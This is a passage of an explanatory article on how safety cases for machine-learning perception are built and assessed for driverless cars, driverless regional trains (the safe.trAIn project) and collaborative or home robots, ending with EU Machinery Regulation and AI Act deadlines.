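By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall of a driverless fleet usually means a software update, so the cars may never visit a workshop, but engineers still have to find the cause.

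Waymo disclosed the causes of two of its 2024 recalls. In the first, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. The software detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly. In the second, a car drove into a wooden utility pole because the software gave the pole a low damage score, underestimating the harm a collision would do. In both cases, the software could have passed a test that only compared its detections with labels.

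Poor visibility is more clearly a perception problem. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars that crashed were using a camera-based driver-assistance system. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond appropriately.

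Glare and fog are obvious triggering conditions under ISO 21448, and excluding them from the operational design domain would help only if the car could detect them in time. A driver-assistance system also depends on the driver to watch the road. The safety case may include the driver as a backup, but low sun can blind the driver and the camera at the same time.

### When no perception output remains

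In the systems described so far, a network reports objects and other software decides what to do. Some developers instead train one network to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. Tesla adopted this *end-to-end* approach for its driver-assistance system in 2024, and the British company Wayve also uses it. Such a network may respond to pedestrians without listing them, so engineers can't measure how often it fails to detect one within 50 metres.

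A car driven by an end-to-end network can still hit someone, but its safety case no longer has the steps that connect that hazard to a single image. In the stopped-car example, 1,546 recorded frames were enough to support a limit of about one dangerous series of misses in 10,000 approaches. To support the same limit for an end-to-end network, engineers would have to test whole approaches, and the zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 without a failure. So few frames were enough only because Salay and colleagues assumed that misses were independent. Testing whole approaches doesn't require that assumption about frames, but the approaches themselves must be independent and representative.

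An end-to-end network can learn to use information that a conventional detector discards because its designers didn't think to list it, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road. It may also avoid failures like the one with the utility pole, where the car detected the pole but misjudged its importance. However, engineers have more trouble finding out why the car failed, and they have to repeat the driving tests after retraining. Salay and colleagues designed their argument so that a new detector requires new miss rates but leaves most of the other claims intact.

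Developers can train an end-to-end driving network to identify pedestrians in an additional output, which engineers can compare with labels. However, the part of the network that drives may not use that output. The network could identify a pedestrian correctly and still drive on, or brake for one missing from the output. Waymo says it trains the whole system together but keeps explicit representations of objects and road features between perception and planning, so that separate software can check the proposed path.

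Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz run a conventional driving system alongside an end-to-end one, and a separate function selects between them. This resembles the Simplex pattern, so if engineers can verify the conventional system, the safety case could rest mainly on it.

Some newer driving networks include a language model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines a case in which a slow response delays the steering, so that even a correct decision comes too late. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are still incomplete for language models in vehicles.

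A conventional guard could limit the harm from a late or wrong decision, but it needs its own perception. Engineers who removed the object list from the main system would therefore have to specify and test one for the guard, unless the guard brakes for any obstacle.

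## How trains and robots are assessed

Braking for any obstacle is more practical on a railway or a factory floor than on a city street, because few harmless objects get in the way of a train or a robot arm. Rail and factory engineers can also restrict the surroundings, which lets them replace some of the hardest claims about perception with easier ones.

### Seeing far enough to stop

A driverless train doesn't steer. The rails fix its path and the signals keep other trains out of it, so perception only has to establish whether something dangerous is on the track ahead. But steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, and trains need a long distance to stop. If a regional train brakes at 1 m/s² after a delay of two seconds, the distances are roughly these:

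| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 84 m |
| 118 km/h | 600 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,080 m |

A person 600 metres away is about 22 pixels tall and 6 pixels wide in a camera image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees.

The system also has to find its own track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, notes that the task differs from detection on roads because trains must associate each obstacle with a track. *Beyond object identification* (2024) argues that the system must decide whether an object poses a risk, as well as identify it. For example, someone standing a metre from the rails may be waiting on a platform or about to cross.

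Driverless metros mostly avoid this problem by keeping people and objects off the track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) says that measures such as fencing cost too much to justify on main lines, so trains there need their own perception.

### As safe as a driver

Under the European Union's Common Safety Method, a railway applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) find no accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning. They also consider metros too well protected to serve as a comparison, which leaves the human driver as the remaining candidate.

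There is no agreed figure for how good that driver is. A 1993 estimate puts drivers' error probability at 1 percent. Thomas and Conrad mention a simpler assumption of one error per thousand hours, and they also cite a recent accident study in which drivers could avoid only 30 percent of collisions even in good visibility. The first two figures measure how often drivers make errors, while the third measures how often they can avoid a collision. A driver who sees a fallen tree immediately but can't stop in time has made no error but still hits it.

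Thomas and Conrad suggest that better data on drivers could justify much lower requirements for perception. That seems reasonable for obstacles that appear too late for anyone to stop, but it's a poor reason to accept a system that misses a person a driver would have seen from far away. The comparison with drivers should therefore separate the two cases.

### What EN 50716 provides

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, rates development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025) quotes its rating for artificial intelligence and machine learning as "NR" (not recommended) for SIL 1 to 4. For software with only "basic integrity", below SIL 1, the standard makes no recommendation either way. An annex describes the technology and says that there is no generally accepted way to verify it.

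Röhrig, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, writes that a developer can still depart from the standard with a justification specific to the application. But a learned component also fails many of the standard's other requirements for development activities and documents. Developers can borrow measures from documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety. No ready-made set exists, so they have to show in each case that the measures are effective enough for the required SIL.

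### The safe.trAIn project

The German project safe.trAIn tried to build such a case for a regional train with no staff on board. Siemens led the project from January 2022 to March 2025, and its 16 partners included three of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. The project studied two functions, detecting people on the track and detecting large objects that could endanger passengers (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*).

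Regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the project set a limit on failures per obstacle instead of per hour. The system may fail in at most 1 percent of cases, which matches the 1993 estimate for drivers. Meller and colleagues equate this limit with SIL 2. In IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, SIL 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 to 1 percent for rarely needed functions. The project therefore chose the least demanding value in that range.

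The zero-failure bound implies that 300 independent encounters without a miss would demonstrate the target, while a pedestrian detector for cars might need 30 million. A single train would take more than 300 years to meet 300 dangerous obstacles by chance, but engineers can stage them. The main question is then whether the staged encounters resemble real ones.

Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, evaluates the failure probability over a set of scenarios and defines it as 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles the system detects. The target doesn't limit false alarms. A train that braked for nothing once a month would make at least 12 unnecessary stops for every real obstacle. Thomas and Conrad treat avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal in its own right.

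The project also produced what Meller and colleagues call the first ODD taxonomy for railways, adapted from the British taxonomy for cars. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, the railway taxonomy became the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004. An ODD can list the conditions in which the train must slow down, needs human supervision, or must stop running automatically. The engineers also divided the space ahead of the train into three zones. An object in the danger zone triggers an immediate response, one in the warning zone makes the train prepare to respond, and one in the outer zone is only tracked. All three zones depend on locating the track correctly.

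### A landscape of AI concerns

The safety argument follows a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of learned systems that could make them unsafe. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) break each concern into goals for the application, turn the goals into requirements that are either met or not, and then choose measurements to check them.

The network that finds the track is one example. One concern is that its image labels may be inaccurate, since one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure. The engineers therefore write labelling rules and test the labellers on them. They also train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones, and require the difference in performance to stay below a threshold. For synthetic images, they compare the network's accuracy and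 internal activity with those on real images.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds blank for experts to fill in. An assessor can use the structure to find missing evidence, but not to determine how much accuracy the train needs. They also exclude deliberate attacks because these were considered extremely unlikely in the project's risk analysis. An operator would have to recheck that judgement as new attack methods appear.

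Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. They dismiss one more, a change in what counts as an obstacle, because people won't evolve during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

- *Synthetic data* may differ from real data in ways that affect the network.
- *Corner cases* require a way to find rare combinations within the ODD, and a reliable detector for scenes outside the training data.
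- *Uncertainty* in the network's outputs was outside the project's scope.
- *Data drift* requires a monitor that notices changing conditions in service. Methods exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

These gaps directly affect the 1 percent target. If engineers can't stage enough encounters with real objects, they need synthetic ones, and then the argument depends on the first item in the list.

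### What the assessors found

The prototype used cameras, lidar and a map, with several learned detectors for people and large objects. Siemens Mobility recorded test runs at a railway site in Berlin, where the train approached dummies of people and cars. Other partners added synthetic images.

One check tested which visual concepts the network used to recognise an obstacle. Zeller reports identical scores for a person on the rails and a vehicle on the rails, and concludes that the network relied on context common to both. If that context was the rails, the network might respond differently where snow or plants cover them.

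The prototype could not detect obstacles at the required range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. Röhrig adds that its detection performance was insufficient for the intended use, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved the result. He found parts of the safety argument unconvincing, including the choice of thresholds, the size and representativeness of the tests, and the subjective interpretation of heat maps. Nobody had qualified the training tools, although a fault in one could change the finished network without anyone noticing.

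The reports differ on redundancy. Meller and colleagues present separate detection paths, with and without AI, as a basic design principle. Röhrig writes that the project considered such paths but did not implement them. A future applicant would have to settle this point.

Röhrig still calls the general method promising, and Meller and colleagues report that the TÜV organisations found it plausible. The method adds an unusual section, which the project called "section 2½", to the standard railway safety report. Engineers use it to record dangerous failures they found in tests but could not correct, often because retraining might cause new ones. Both TÜV companies expect assessment to rely less on checking conformity with rules and more on individual expert judgement, which could lead two competent assessors to different conclusions about the same train.

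A later German project, AutomatedTrain, had an easier task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes driverless trips to and from sidings, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. In Global Railway Review, a Siemens Mobility executive says the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. But at 40 km/h, the train in the table above needs a sensing range of only about a seventh of the 600 metres that safe.trAIn required, so the result doesn't show that perception works at the range a fast regional train needs.

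### Why factories trust simple sensors

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences or light curtains. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across an opening. When something blocks a beam, the receiver switches off its outputs and the robot stops. The most likely faults, such as a dead lamp, a cut cable or a power failure, have the same effect. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and stops the robot if it detects anything inside a set zone. It also checks itself for faults such as a dirty window.

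Neither sensor has to recognise a person. The standard for these devices, IEC 61496, defines detection in terms of size and reflectance, using test pieces such as a rod of a given diameter or a very dark surface. An engineer can push the rod into the beam and see whether the outputs switch off.

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. The upper three levels correspond roughly to SILs in IEC 61508:

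| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Approximate SIL |
|---|---|---|
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for individual safety functions and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. PL d is typical for a function that stops a robot before it reaches someone.

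A learned person detector at PL d would need hardware that detects its own faults and stops the robot in time, which engineers can achieve with conventional methods such as duplicate processors. It would also need a worst-case reaction time, a limit on position error, and evidence that the software has no dangerous design faults. That evidence is the hardest to provide. The failure rates in the table mainly describe random hardware faults, so a computer with no such faults could meet them while running a network that never recognises a kneeling worker. A test rod also cannot represent every posture and item of clothing.

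If we also apply the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour to failures to detect a person, the zero-failure bound requires 3 million hours without a dangerous miss. A thousand robots working day and night could accumulate that in about four months, but people would have to approach them often and in varied ways.

### How far away the robot must stop

A robot that shares its space with people can keep moving as long as it could stop before contact. The required separation is

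S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second. The system may wait 0.1 seconds for the next frame, process it for 0.1 seconds, miss two frames (0.2 seconds), and need another 0.1 seconds to send the stop command. T_r is then 0.5 seconds. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the calculation is:

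| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | Person walks at 1.6 m/s for 0.8 s | 1.28 m |
| v_r T_r | Robot moves at 1 m/s before braking | 0.50 m |
| B | Robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Reach of a body part before detection | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.30 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |
| S | Required separation | 2.35 m |

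A laser scanner with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a position error of 10 centimetres would need only 1.86 metres, even though that includes 85 centimetres for an outstretched arm because the scanner detects only the legs. Without the two missed frames, the camera would need 1.83 metres. Each missed frame adds 26 centimetres, so a two-second run of misses would add 5.2 metres.

The position error Z_d must also be a limit the system can rely on, and a conformal margin, like those for railway signals, does not provide one.

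### Certified cameras

The established certified safety cameras measure geometry instead of recognising people. Pilz's SafetyEYE watches a workspace from above with three cameras and stops the machine if an object enters a protected volume. It is suitable for functions up to PL d if the cameras stay fixed and the lighting is adequate. SICK's safeVisionary2, which measures distance from the travel time of light, reaches PL c. On a mobile robot, it can supplement a laser scanner by detecting objects above or below the scanner's beam.

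Veo Robotics obtained certification to PL d for FreeMove, which combined several depth cameras around a robot. FreeMove treated any space the cameras could not see as possibly occupied by a person. This removes the most dangerous kind of error, because a hidden worker counts as an obstacle. However, a badly placed pallet that blocks the cameras' view could also keep the robot from moving.

As in the layered design for cars, a manufacturer can add a learned detector that slows the robot early, so the certified sensor rarely has to stop it.

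### Robots without a fence

A home has no controlled entrance, and the people in it have had no safety training. A toddler can crawl beneath a scanner's beam. A child may run at 3 m/s, which would raise the required separation in the example from 2.35 to 3.47 metres, more than many kitchens allow. With the same braking force, a robot slowed to 0.25 m/s would still need about 2.3 metres, because the child covers most of that distance.

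Home robots therefore have to rely more on low speeds, light arms and soft surfaces to limit the force of a collision. That makes safety less dependent on perception, but it doesn't help when the robot is carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil. Cutting the power is the usual fallback, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. In 2025, ISO was revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots more broadly and drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance, including those with legs. A standard for legged robots in factories can be written for sites with trained workers and a manager, so it won't establish what a humanoid must detect in a home.

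### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to both home and industrial robots. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety component or built-in safety function with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It isn't clear whether this includes a network whose weights are frozen before sale. If a laser scanner provides the protection and a network only makes the robot work more smoothly, the network is not a safety function, so manufacturers have a strong reason to keep the two separate.

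The EU AI Act would originally have imposed a second set of duties on the same products. An amendment removed this overlap by moving machinery to the part of the Act that leaves most requirements to sector law (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It took effect on 27 July 2026 (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for systems that remain directly under the Act.

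| System | Where the high-risk duties come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that remain directly under the Act | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety functions in machinery, including robots | Machinery Regulation, once amended | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety functions in trains, cars and aircraft | Sector law | Depends on the sector's rules |

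The AI Act's duties for machinery are moving to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what the European Commission must add to that regulation, including the AI Act's central requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The central requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle need only one conformity assessment. From January 2027 until the new rules are in place, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance.

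Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles of the Act apply directly to trains, cars and aircraft. The Act's main requirements will apply to their perception systems only as the EU writes them into each sector's rules. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum miss rate. An assessor examining a robot's person detector in 2028 will still need a technical standard, or a well-argued case from the manufacturer, to decide what miss rate is acceptable.
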